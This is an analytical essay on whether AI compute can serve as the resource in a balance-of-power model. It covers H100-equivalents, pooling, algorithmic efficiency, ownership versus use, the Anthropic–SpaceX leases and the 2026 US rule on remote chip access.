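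A transfer also changes the terms of the next one. Fearon's *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* presents a separate model in which two states bargain over territory in successive periods, and each division determines their odds of winning a war in the next. E's transfer is safe only because it leaves A at exactly half.

A gift can benefit the giver too. *Forming Alliances in the Fog of War* (2026) analyses two players who fight a common adversary on separate fronts. Each side spreads its budget over many contests, and the adversary chooses how much to send to each front. Suppose the fronts are equally valuable, the players have budgets of 1 and 9, and the adversary has 3.5. Under the standard payoffs for such games, the adversary does best to send 3 against the weaker player and 0.5 against the stronger one. The weaker player can expect to win 17% of its front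 and the stronger player 97%. If the stronger player gives one unit of its budget to the weaker player, the adversary does best to send everything against the weaker player, and the players' expected winnings rise to 29% and 100%. Allies may therefore want a transferable resource even when nobody is trying to buy off an attacker.

### Knowing who holds what

A measure is observable if every actor can know how much of it every other actor holds. When actors know one another's holdings only within a range, they may disagree about who is winning.

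Suppose A and E, with 160 units, face B, C and D, with 140. Each side knows its own total but can estimate the other's only to within 20%. B, C and D might then estimate their opponents' total at anywhere from 128 to 192. If their estimate is 130, they expect to win, and A and E may expect to win too. If the error is at most 10%, the lowest possible estimate is 144, so B, C and D expect to lose. Both sides can expect to win only if the error exceeds 12.5%.

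Fearon shows why such disagreements are dangerous. Two states bargain over $100, and a war would cost each of them $20. If both think a war would be an even match, each expects to gain $30 from fighting, and any split that gives both more than that is better than war. If each is certain it would win, each expects to gain $80, and no split of $100 can give both that much.

Rational leaders with the same information should reach the same estimate, so Fearon traces this kind of disagreement to private information. States could in principle resolve it by sharing what they know, but each has an incentive to lie. In the five-actor example, suppose A hides 10 of its 120 units. E believes A holds 110 and the total is 290, so it sends 35 units to bring A to 145. A then actually holds 155 of 300, which makes it predominant and wins it the whole system.

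Even a perfect measure of power would not guarantee peace. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength". Fearon replies that states can agree on their chances of winning and still fight, because one may not know how willing the other is to bear the losses of war, and may demand more than the other will concede. A measure of resources leaves out that willingness.

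### Keeping the total fixed

A resource is conserved if one actor can gain only what others lose, so the total R stays the same. Growth and destruction both break this condition. In Fearon's example, a war destroys $40 of the $100 at stake. Wagner found that constant-sum systems and systems with a changing total both have at least one distribution of power that leads to peace. A changing total therefore doesn't rule out stability, but it changes the coalition sums.

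Copying changes them most sharply. Suppose E's 40 units are a program, and a copy adds 40 units to the power of any actor without one. E gives copies to B, C and D, which now hold 90, 90 and 80. The total rises from 300 to 420. A has lost nothing, but its share falls from 40% to 29%, and no single partner is now enough for it to win. The smaller share hurts A only in a contest where it has to outmatch the others.

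Copying also changes what a threatened actor can offer. If E gives A a copy of its program, E keeps all 40 of its units and A holds 160, against 180 for everyone else. A still has less than half the total, so the copy doesn't satisfy it. A would need 60 units of copies, which is more than E has. A resource that can be copied is also unlikely to be additive. A and E don't have 200 units when they work together, because they have the same program twice and the second copy adds nothing.

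### Duration, withdrawal and the questions to ask

The model describes a single moment, but resources can wear out or become obsolete at different rates. If A's 120 units lose half their value in a year and everyone else's keep theirs, A and B will hold 110 of 240 units and lose a contest they would have won a year earlier. Kitchen warns against the related mistake of measuring only current spending, which leaves out what an actor bought in earlier years.

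An actor may also hold a resource only as long as someone else allows it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers chips with built-in mechanisms for verifying and enforcing agreements. In its simplest scheme for a mutual veto, the chips would need an operating licence, which each bloc of states could use to disable much of the others' AI compute. Suppose that 50 of A's 120 units run on a licence that B can revoke. If B leaves their coalition, A loses B's 50 units and 50 of its own. That leaves A with 70 of the remaining 250 units, too few to win even with C, so B's own 50 units greatly understate its power over A.

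A binding contract could stop B from revoking the licence, but that might not make the system safer. Wagner found that a greater ability to make binding agreements can reduce stability, because a reliable agreement between attackers would remove the conflict that protects their victim.

Before using any candidate as rᵢ, a modeller should be able to answer these questions:

- By what steps does this resource help an actor prevail in the stated contest, and what other inputs does it need?
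- On what scale does the power of two actors working together equal the sum of their separate powers?
- How much of it can an actor hand over, how quickly, and how much can the recipient use?
- Who can check the holdings, how large are the errors, and who gains by hiding or exaggerating them?
- When one actor gets more, does anyone else get less?
- How long does it keep its value?
- Who can withdraw it or switch it off?

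## Compute as a unit of power

Of the six candidates, compute looks most like the resource in the balance-of-power model. Two companies cannot use the same chip at the same time, and owners can sell or rent out chips in almost any quantity. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic agreed to rent a whole data centre from its rival xAI, with the computing power of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and the deal did not require moving any chips. Governments can also locate compute. In *The Closing Window*, a paper on whether states will still be able to restrain AI development, Barnett (2026) notes that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power.

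Some analysts infer power directly from compute. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) models competition between states and assumes that the total speed of a nation's AI hardware determines its power in AI. Clancy and Naugle also compare AI with air forces, where a few modern aircraft may beat many old ones, so they propose counting a nation's leading AI models as well as its compute. Their model of competition leaves out better training methods, which are the main reason to doubt compute as a measure of power.

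### The H100-equivalent

AI chips differ too much in speed for a plain count to mean anything. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a database from a research group that tracks the AI industry, converts them to a common unit:

H100-equivalents = (chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ H100's peak 8-bit operations per second) × number of chips

An 8-bit operation is arithmetic on numbers that take up eight binary digits. If a chip doesn't support 8-bit operations, Epoch AI uses its 16-bit speed instead. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

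Converting chip counts to H100-equivalents can also shrink a total. The H20, which Nvidia designed around US export controls, peaks at 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, about 0.15 times the H100's 1,979 trillion. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 139,117 H20s in the first quarter of 2024, or 20,807 H100-equivalents.

Holdings in this unit can be added together only because the unit measures peak speed, and Epoch AI cautions that a chip's usefulness depends on the workload. To answer a user's question, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory over and over, and it often spends more time waiting for memory than calculating. The H20 has more memory than the H100 (96 gigabytes against 80) and reads it faster, so for this task it equals far more than the 0.15 of an H100 that its peak speed implies.

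In November 2026, Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, published an index for Epoch AI that also takes account of memory and the links between chips. Inference means running a trained model, as opposed to training it. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), the index gives Nvidia's newer GB300 chip about 25 times the capacity of an H100 when the model works as an agent, carrying out long tasks in many steps. By peak 8-bit speed, the GB300 is only 2.5 times as good. Suppose three companies own these chips:

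| Company | Chips | H100-equivalents | Agentic inference capacity (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 1,000,000 H100s | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| K | 200,000 GB300s | 500,000 | 5,000,000 |
| L | 400,000 H100s | 400,000 | 400,000 |

J holds 53% of the H100-equivalents and is predominant. On the inference index, K is predominant with 78%. Both columns describe the same chips.

Even a single machine's inference capacity depends on its workload, so the index depends on the workload it assumes. Nexithon Technologies cites a test in which one of Nvidia's newest racks produced about 48,900 tokens (word fragments) per second while serving 1,536 requests at once, or 32 per user. With five requests, the same type of machine produced 804 per second, but each user received 161. An actor that wants fast agents would therefore measure the same rack differently from one that wants cheap agents.

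### Pooling chips

A chip's value depends on which other chips it works with, so allies' combined compute may not equal the sum of their holdings. The GB300 usually comes in racks that link 72 chips, while the B300 uses the same silicon in groups of eight. Nexithon Technologies reports that the 72-chip racks have about 1.9 times the modelled inference capacity per chip. If 72 chips in nine separate groups have a capacity of 72 units, the same number in one rack has about 137. Allies can't get this gain by signing a treaty, because the links are part of the hardware.

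Allies with different kinds of chips might gain by dividing the work. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) reports that AI agents vary substantially in how much calculation they need relative to memory speed and memory size. Suppose one company's chips can do 100 units of calculation and 40 of memory reading, another's can do 40 and 100, and every answer takes one unit of each. Working separately, the companies can produce 40 answers each, or 80 in total. With perfect division of labour, they could produce 140. They would need fast connections and software that splits each answer between the two kinds of chip, so a real alliance could expect only part of the gain.

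Distance matters much less for inference than for training. Users' requests are mostly independent of one another, so two data centres on different continents can serve almost as many people as two next door. In training, the chips work on the same model and have to keep combining their results. If one site takes time T over each step of training, and two equal sites need time s to exchange results, the two together are faster than one by a factor of

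T / (T/2 + s)

If a training step takes ten seconds at one site, two sites splitting the work need five seconds plus the time to exchange results. With a one-second exchange, the two sites together are 1.67 times as fast as one. With a five-second exchange, the second site adds no speed. Exchanging results only once every ten steps would cut the average delay from five seconds to half a second and raise the speedup to 1.82. But the sites' copies of the model would drift apart between exchanges, so each step might improve the model less.

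Developers have made some progress in training models across separate sites. Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes training the models on groups of 8,960 chips spread over multiple data centres. In the same year, the start-up Prime Intellect trained a much smaller model, INTELLECT-2, partly on machines provided by contributors around the world. These machines generated attempts at problems, which requires little communication, and a central cluster used the results to update the weights. Neither case shows that rival companies could pool their chips for the largest training runs, because Google is one company with its own network and Prime Intellect used a type of training that is unusually easy to divide.

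Barnett says further research might make it possible to train the most advanced models across many small clusters, though he notes that this would still take a large total amount of compute. Companies meanwhile keep building bigger sites, which Epoch AI says make it easier to train more capable models. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

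The largest actor benefits if its rivals lose effective compute when they pool their chips. In the five-actor example, A holds 120 units and its four rivals hold 180 between them. If A's units are all at one site and its rivals lose a quarter of theirs by working at a distance, the rivals have the equivalent of 135 units and can still beat A. If they lose more than a third, they have the equivalent of less than 120, and A is in effect predominant with 40% of the chips. This applies to a contest to train the best model, but in a contest to serve users the loss may be close to zero, in which case the rivals can still beat A.

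### Training a model and running it

The same chips can often both train and run models, so an actor's total is potential power in either contest. But Barnett writes that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, while a cluster of only a few can run it. A government that wants to use one copy for a military purpose needs only one such cluster, whereas serving millions of people takes many.

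A coalition that controls 95% of compute could therefore use more compute for training than everyone else and still fail to stop an outsider from running a model the outsider has obtained. In the balance-of-power model, such a coalition can win the contest over training without being able to block in the contest over running models. Clancy and Naugle's single total for a nation's AI hardware does not show this difference.

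### Stock and flow

An actor's stock of compute is everything it has installed, and the flow is what it adds in a given period. Modellers who use the stock as rᵢ have to decide when to start counting a chip, because chips take time to reach data centres and start working. About 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If the delay is one quarter, about 16 million of them were operating at the end of the year, and if it is two quarters, about 12 million were.

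Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimate that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it isn't statistically significant and could be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, shows up in the sales figures.

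In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li (November 2026) reported that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold over a year when measured by peak 8-bit speed, but 4.6-fold when measured by capacity for running agents. The second figure is much higher because newer chips have better memory and networking.

This growth breaks the model's assumption of a fixed total. If the stock grows 2.6-fold in a year, chips less than a year old make up about 62% of it. An actor that holds exactly half of the world's compute and buys nothing for a year falls to 19%, or to 11% if compute is measured by agentic inference. An actor that starts with 10% and gets 40% of the new chips rises to 28%. The settlement in the five-actor example, where A stops at exactly half, would last only if each actor bought new chips in proportion to its existing share.

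Over a few months, compute is closer to being conserved, because chip factories can produce only so much in a quarter and a chip that one company buys is not available to another. But even this limit can change quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which makes chips for Google, doubled the computing power of its shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026. It shipped about 65% more chips, and each chip was more powerful. Whoever decides which buyers get the new chips also has power that counting installed chips does not measure.

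### How well outsiders can count

Epoch AI bases its estimates on companies' reported revenue, analysts' research and media reports, and publishes ranges for many of the estimates. For example, it puts Nvidia's sales of H100s and the closely related H200s in the last quarter of 2023 at 422,172, with a 90% range from 355,867 to 500,558, or from 16% below the central estimate to 19% above it. When A and E faced B, C and D with 160 units against 140, errors of more than 12.5% were enough for both sides to expect to win.

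Comparisons between companies may be more reliable than these ranges suggest. As Epoch AI explains, part of the uncertainty is about the total number of Nvidia chips. If that total is too high, the estimate for every large buyer is probably too high as well, and their shares change little. Leaving out smuggled chips, as Epoch AI's figures for China do, is a different kind of error because it affects some actors and not others.

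Compute can also be estimated from electricity. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converted to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. The conversion requires a guess about which chips use the power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives an example in which a company adds 100 megawatts in a year when Nvidia sold a million H100s, each needing 1,500 watts, and a million older A100s, each needing 1,000. If the company bought the two chips in the same proportion as total sales, it has 40,000 of each, with the H100s using 60 megawatts and the A100s 40. An A100 counts as about 0.32 of an H100, so the total is roughly 53,000 H100-equivalents. The total would be 67,000 if the company had bought only H100s and 32,000 if it had bought only A100s, so in this example the estimate could vary by about a factor of two depending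 on the chips.

### The objection from better algorithms

Even a perfect count of chips would not measure what their owners can do with them, because algorithmic progress, meaning better methods for designing and training models, yields more capable models from the same compute. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates of these models' training compute had typically been too high.

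An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second at its peak. If training achieves 40% of that peak, a million H100s would take about three days to perform 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had the equivalent of a million or more H100s by the end of 2025, so its total stock of chips can't have limited the size of those training runs.

A company with less compute can still do a bigger training run. The largest run that Epoch AI lists used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations and produced xAI's Grok 4, although xAI probably had less compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025.

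Analysts deal with this by defining effective compute:

effective compute = e × C

Here C is the amount of compute and e, the efficiency factor, is how much compute an older reference method would need to match one unit used with the current method. If a developer now needs a sixth of the compute it needed last year for the same result, its e has risen sixfold. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated an annual gain of about that size in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Their method puts the results of many tests of AI models on one scale, and Epoch AI describes it as an early attempt. Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year.

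If every actor's e rises by the same factor, nothing changes in the coalition sums, because each rᵢ and the total R all grow together. What matters is how far one actor's algorithms are ahead of the others'. Suppose that in the five-actor example the units are chips, and B's algorithms are six months ahead of everyone else's. Its efficiency advantage is the square root of the annual gain:

| Annual gain in efficiency | B's advantage | B's effective compute | A's effective compute | Result |
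|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.7 | 87 | 120 | A is still the largest |
| 6-fold | 2.4 | 122 | 120 | B is slightly ahead |
| 60-fold | 7.7 | 387 | 120 | B is predominant |

B has only 50 of the 300 chips in every row, but it could be a distant second or rule the system, depending on where the rate of progress falls within its range of uncertainty.

The effective compute of two actors also can't simply be added, because the total depends on whether they share methods. With a sixfold annual gain, A and B together have 242 units if each uses its own methods and 416 if B shares its methods with A. But if B shared, A alone would have 294 of the 546 units in the system and be predominant, so B has a strong reason not to. A could instead rent its chips to B, which would give B the advantage.

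Algorithmic progress matters in a race to a fixed level of capability even when everyone shares it. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, a result that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 3 × 10²⁴ in two years. A coalition that could stop others from training such a model by withholding chips would gradually lose that ability, even if its share of the world's compute never fell. Barnett considers the extreme case in which a single consumer chip could train a dangerous model, and concludes that controlling compute would probably no longer be a feasible way to govern AI.

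### Whether anyone can observe efficiency

To work out a rival's e, an analyst needs to know how good its model is, how much compute went into it, and how much the reference method would have needed to match it. Developers have recently made model quality a little easier to judge. In November 2026 OpenAI published the trend in its pretraining loss, and Kaplan responded with Anthropic's. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. Kaplan stresses that this measure leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve problems and write code. Two companies' losses are also comparable only if both measure them on the same text, and an analyst can't work out e from a loss curve without knowing the compute behind each model.

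Other measures give conflicting results. Epoch AI reports that the cost of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Those figures reflect cheaper chips and lower prices as well as better algorithms. In a discussion of *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference*, one participant reran the calculation on other tests and got a slower rate on one and a faster rate on another, with much more noise.

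Developers also have a reason to hide the details. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had unusually broad access to Anthropic when it assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could accelerate other developers. Even with access to that evidence, METR and Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure how to interpret it. It is therefore unrealistic for a model to assume that every actor knows a developer's efficiency factor when the developer itself can barely measure it.

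### Compute as the source of better algorithms

Defenders of compute can reasonably reply that better algorithms come partly from compute. Researchers test a new training method by training models with it, and most ideas fail, so a company with more chips can try more of them. Kaplan credited most of the recent gains to algorithms but still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds that AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. The more research these systems do, the more directly a company can use chips to produce new ideas.

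If this link is strong, compute still ranks the actors correctly, but sums of their compute are no longer a reliable measure of combined power. For example, if each actor's e is proportional to its compute, its effective compute grows with the square of its number of chips. A is predominant on that squared scale in the five-actor example.

The link is unlikely to be that tight. Ideas spread through publications, conversations and people who change jobs, so a small developer can benefit from a large one's experiments. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had substantially less compute than OpenAI in 2025. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 nevertheless set a new record on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities in November 2026, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic was adding compute very quickly in 2026, which weakens this evidence,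 but its earlier disadvantage clearly hadn't left it with worse algorithms.

A developer's power also depends on how much of its compute it uses for research. One that uses most of its chips to serve customers may improve its methods more slowly than a smaller rival that uses most of its chips for experiments. Outsiders usually can't see this split. Anthropic has proposed a way to measure how developers allocate their compute and has published a snapshot of its own allocation.

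## Owners, users and hosts of compute

A modeller has to decide which compute counts as a developer's before asking how the developer divides it between research and customers. One company may own a chip that another rents, and the data centre that houses it may be in a third country. The owner decides who may rent the chip, the tenant decides what to run on it, and the host country's government can inspect the data centre or cut off its electricity. The compute an actor owns, the compute it uses and the compute on its territory are therefore separate measures, and an actor can rank near the top on one and at the bottom on another.

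### Owners and users

Five US companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned over 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google owned about a quarter of the world total, mostly as TPUs, the chips it designs itself. Meta owned the equivalent of about 2.3 million H100s. If chip makers had sold 20 million H100-equivalents by then, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle must have owned roughly 7 million between them. Oracle owned the least of these three, since Epoch AI counts Microsoft and Amazon among the four largest owners.

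Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) adds up the compute that five developers use for research, training and inference, whoever owns it. One of the five is SpaceXAI, the new name of Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. The table gives figures in H100-equivalents. The last column is the range that Epoch AI considers 90% likely to contain the true figure for use.

| Company | Owned, end of 2025 | Used for AI development and services, December 2025 | 90% interval for use |
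|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Google DeepMind) | about 5,000,000 | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Meta (Meta Superintelligence Labs) | about 2,300,000 | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together | roughly 7,000,000 | no estimate | |
| OpenAI | very little | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Anthropic | very little | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| SpaceXAI | about 550,000 at its two main sites | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |
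| Chinese companies together | about 1,000,000 | no estimate | |

OpenAI owns almost no compute but is probably the largest user. Google owns nearly three times as much compute as OpenAI uses, but its AI division, Google DeepMind, may have less available than OpenAI. Epoch AI attributes the difference to Google's other uses of its chips. About half of Google's compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers, and part of the rest runs systems that have little to do with leading AI models. Similarly, in mid-2025 Meta used about half of its AI compute to choose the posts and advertisements that people see on Instagram and its other services.

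The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the compute in operation if chips take one quarter to install. Smaller developers, companies that run freely available models, and work on robotics, biology, sound and images account for much of the rest. OpenAI's share of the total R is 28% if a model includes only the five developers and 11% if it counts all operating chips.

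Even "use" is hard to define precisely. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models on machines that OpenAI does not control. Epoch AI estimates that these machines may equal up to about a quarter of OpenAI's own compute, but leaves them out of OpenAI's total. Its total for Anthropic does include the machines on which Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Anthropic's models for their customers, because Anthropic pays for them. OpenAI can't move Microsoft's machines over to research, so they add nothing to its strength in a training race. They might add to its strength in a contest for customers, although OpenAI has received no share of the revenue from these sales since April 2026.

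### Hosts

There is much less data on where the chips are. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and Heim, 2025) collected public information on about 500 large AI computing clusters. The United States hosted about 75% of their combined performance, China 15% and the European Union about 5%. However, the paper estimates that its dataset covered only 10–20% of the world's total. The dataset leaves out most smaller installations and any cluster that nobody has announced or reported, and it stops in early 2025, before a year in which the global stock of compute roughly tripled.

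The sample probably overstates China's share of compute. China hosts 15% of the compute in the sample, but Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI compute. Foreign owners are unlikely to explain the gap, because US export rules keep foreign companies from installing many advanced chips in China. Smuggling could explain it only if Chinese companies held about 2 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI attributes to someone else. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that smugglers and other unauthorised sellers shipped over 100,000 Nvidia chips to China in 2024, about a twentieth of that number. The sample's 75% figure for the United States is no more reliable.

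Whether host shares matter depends on the type of contest. In a long competition to build better models, an American company's data centre in Malaysia is probably as useful to the company as one in Texas. In a war or a diplomatic crisis, the host government may matter more than the company paying for the compute, because its police can reach the building.

### A lease as a transfer

Anthropic announced in May 2026 that it would use all the compute at Colossus 1, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. The site had over 220,000 Nvidia chips, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s because some are faster than an H100. This changed who uses the chips, but SpaceX still owns them and the United States still hosts them.

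Applied to the December 2025 figures, the lease would raise Anthropic's compute from 1,190,000 to 1,490,000 and lower SpaceXAI's from 615,000 to 315,000, without changing any company's share of ownership. Anthropic would go from having about twice SpaceXAI's compute to almost five times as much. Both companies added other chips in 2026, so these figures are not their actual holdings, but they show the size of the transfer.

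SpaceX's lease of chips to Anthropic is close to the transfer that the balance-of-power model needs. SpaceX could choose how many chips to lease, and while the lease lasts, Anthropic gains exactly the use that SpaceXAI gives up. Musk said he was comfortable with the deal partly because the company had already moved its own training to a newer site, Colossus 2 (Euronews, 2026). The two companies soon extended the lease to part of that site too.

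Unlike the transfer in the model, a lease lets the giver eventually take the chips back. If E had leased A the 30 units instead of ceding them, A would have to consider what happens when the lease ends, and E could still threaten to reclaim the chips, which the model doesn't allow for.

### Who could cut off the lease

*Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what each company told the US Securities and Exchange Commission. In June, SpaceX described a deal in which Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for about 325,000 chips, and either side could leave on 90 days' notice after the first three months. In October, Anthropic reported a larger deal, worth up to $120.5 billion in total and about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers everything. Neither side can give notice on the first agreement until January 2027, or on the second until March 2027. After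 those dates, either side can again leave on 90 days' notice.

SpaceX could therefore take back the first part of the compute by early April 2027 and the second by the end of May. In a contest that runs through all of 2027, Anthropic can be sure of only about three months' use of the first part and five of the second, but in a race that ends in March it is assured of all the compute until the end. In general, a modeller can count a leased chip as the tenant's for as long as the contract protects the tenant's use of it, and treat its use after that as subject to negotiation.

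It is harder to say whether SpaceX would want to use this power. It told the regulator that it could "easily" redeploy the capacity to other customers because such compute is scarce. Rental prices for AI chips had risen about 30% in 2026 by the time Epoch AI wrote about the lease in May, which supports the claim. But one customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter. Finding someone else to pay $3.1 billion a month might take a while, so SpaceX would probably be reluctant to end the lease.

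Anthropic would have trouble quickly replacing the compute it gets from SpaceX. At the full rate, the SpaceX agreements cost about $37 billion a year. Anthropic expected to spend about $45.8 billion on its committed longer-term capacity in the year to September 2027, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). A further $213.8 billion of arrangements depended on other companies' financing, buildings or approvals, or could end early, and Anthropic expected only $4.3 billion of that by the same date. The SpaceX spending may overstate the number of chips involved, because Anthropic probably pays a high price for speed.

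Musk also wrote that his company reserves the "right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. Euronews noted that the press release did not mention this condition and that nobody had confirmed whether the contract contains it. If it does, its effect depends largely on who decides whether harm has occurred.

Courts can also intervene. In July 2026 the Chinese technology site 钛媒体 reported in *SpaceX旗下Colossus数据中心遭关停令，450亿美元协议面临风险* on a lawsuit that asks a court to shut down the gas turbines powering Colossus 2. The plaintiffs argue that SpaceX runs them without the necessary permits. A judge who agreed could take compute away from Anthropic without either company's consent, even if the judge had no interest in AI.

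This dependence is common across the industry. Anthropic rents most of its other compute from Amazon and Google, and Google DeepMind competes with it directly. OpenAI relies mainly on Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI chips. Google, the world's largest owner of compute, has itself rented capacity from SpaceX. These arrangements give suppliers some power over the largest users that is missing from the users' own totals, as in the example where revoking the operating licence could switch off 50 of A's 120 units.

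### The American rule on remote access

Leasing also lets users get around export controls. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but until November 2026 Chinese companies could, and some did, rent the same chips in other countries and use them over the internet. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia. US authorities also suspect Megaspeed of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China, and have opened a criminal investigation.

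On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department filed a rule against this kind of renting, and it took effect three days later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence from anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips knowing that they will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies a significant volume of compute to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. These include companies whose ultimate parent is in one of those countries. Data centres that already provide such a service have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

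The rule now also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Exporters don't need one if the recipient is an American company or the subsidiary of one and they file certain reports.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 1,979 × 8, or 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. By Barnett's estimates, that is far too few to train a leading model but plenty to run one, so the rule still lets Chinese companies run models abroad on a modest scale.

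Tenants may have somewhat more room than the limit suggests, because it applies to a single data centre, or to several that share work over a network. A company that rents 500 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators might therefore stay within it. That arrangement would work well for answering users' questions, though poorly for training a large model. The rule also exempts recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. The same chips can train a language model the next day, so an inspector would have to know what the tenant is running.

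By the end of November the rule had affected plans and loans more than computing. Alibaba, one of China's largest cloud companies, warned that it could disrupt some of its data-centre expansion abroad (Chan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*). China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures (EconoTimes, 2026, *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule*). Bloomberg reported that banks had slowed or paused lending to projects that serve ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026). Four loans worth $7.8 billion in total faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders, but nobody had reported a cancellation.

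Nobody has yet shown that any Chinese company lost compute it was using. Existing services can continue until February, and the government will consider licences case by case. Earlier evidence is unlikely because there is no public estimate of how much compute Chinese companies rented abroad before the rule. Epoch AI's figure of just over 5% covers only chips those companies own.

### What outsiders can see

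Identifying the owners, users and hosts of compute requires different kinds of evidence. Chip makers' sales and cloud companies' spending provide the most information about owners. To learn about users, outsiders depend on what developers choose to disclose and what journalists find out.

OpenAI is the easiest case because Epoch AI can estimate its compute in two ways, from its power capacity and from its spending on cloud computing, which was reportedly $16.3 billion in 2025. For the end of 2025, the two methods give similar totals of 1.74 million and 1.64 million H100-equivalents, respectively. For a year earlier, they give 384,000 and 506,000, a difference of about a third. The power-based estimate also assumes that OpenAI's capacity figures cover only the computers. If they include cooling and other overheads, which Epoch AI thinks is unlikely, the 2025 total falls to just over a million.

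The main evidence on Anthropic's compute is a leaked OpenAI memo to investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's, but rapid growth late in the year or cheaper chips could explain the difference. Amazon had also installed about 470,000 H100-equivalents for Anthropic at a site in Indiana, which makes a total above a million plausible. Still, a company that is raising money has an incentive to tell investors that its rival is behind, so Fearon's point about incentives to misrepresent one's own strength also applies to claims about a rival's.

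Only SpaceXAI has a narrow 90% interval in the table, from 10% below the central estimate to 14% above, because most of its chips stood at two well-studied sites that it both owned and used. The interval for Google DeepMind runs from 36% below to 61% above, because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips among its businesses. An error that size could easily lead two rival coalitions each to expect to win. SpaceXAI's leases to Anthropic and Google have since made its own use harder to estimate too.

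Satellite images help analysts estimate the size of hosts' data centres. A data centre that draws hundreds of megawatts needs large cooling equipment to remove the heat, and this equipment is often visible from above. Analysts can estimate a site's power draw from the number and size of the cooling units and check the result against building permits. They cannot tell from the images which chips are inside or who is using them. For example, an image of Colossus 1 from April 2026, before the lease, would look much like one from June.

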